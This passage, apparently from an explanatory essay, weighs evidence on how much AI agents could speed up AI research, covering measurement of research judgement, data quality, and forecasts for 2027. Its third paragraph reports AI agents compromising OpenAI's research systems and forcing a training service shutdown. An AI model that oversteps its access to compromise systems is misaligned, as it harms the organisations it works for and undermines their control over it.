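The evidence so far favors Wu's side of this exchange. Loss is easy to measure but leaves out much of what matters, and in Epoch AI's test current models were poor at judging their own research. Patel's tests would be more informative, but they could take months, which is too long to guide research that is supposed to move much faster.

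His argument about data has stronger support. He paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers do this work without expert knowledge of other subjects, so AI that could do their job might itself remove the data bottleneck.

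Security incidents caused by AI agents can also slow AI research, and calculations about computing and data leave them out. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after AI agents had compromised its research systems. Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release stopped for two weeks. That delay was short, but faster research by less trustworthy agents could cause many more.

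Events in 2027 should narrow the disagreement. Erdil already allows for rapid progress, since he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online game shop Steam, as well as laundry-folding robots. The speed-up in research is therefore a better test. If agents do much more of the research by the end of 2027 but progress is still only about twice as fast as before, something other than labour is holding it back, as Erdil suspects. If progress is five or ten times as fast, his 20% will look too low.
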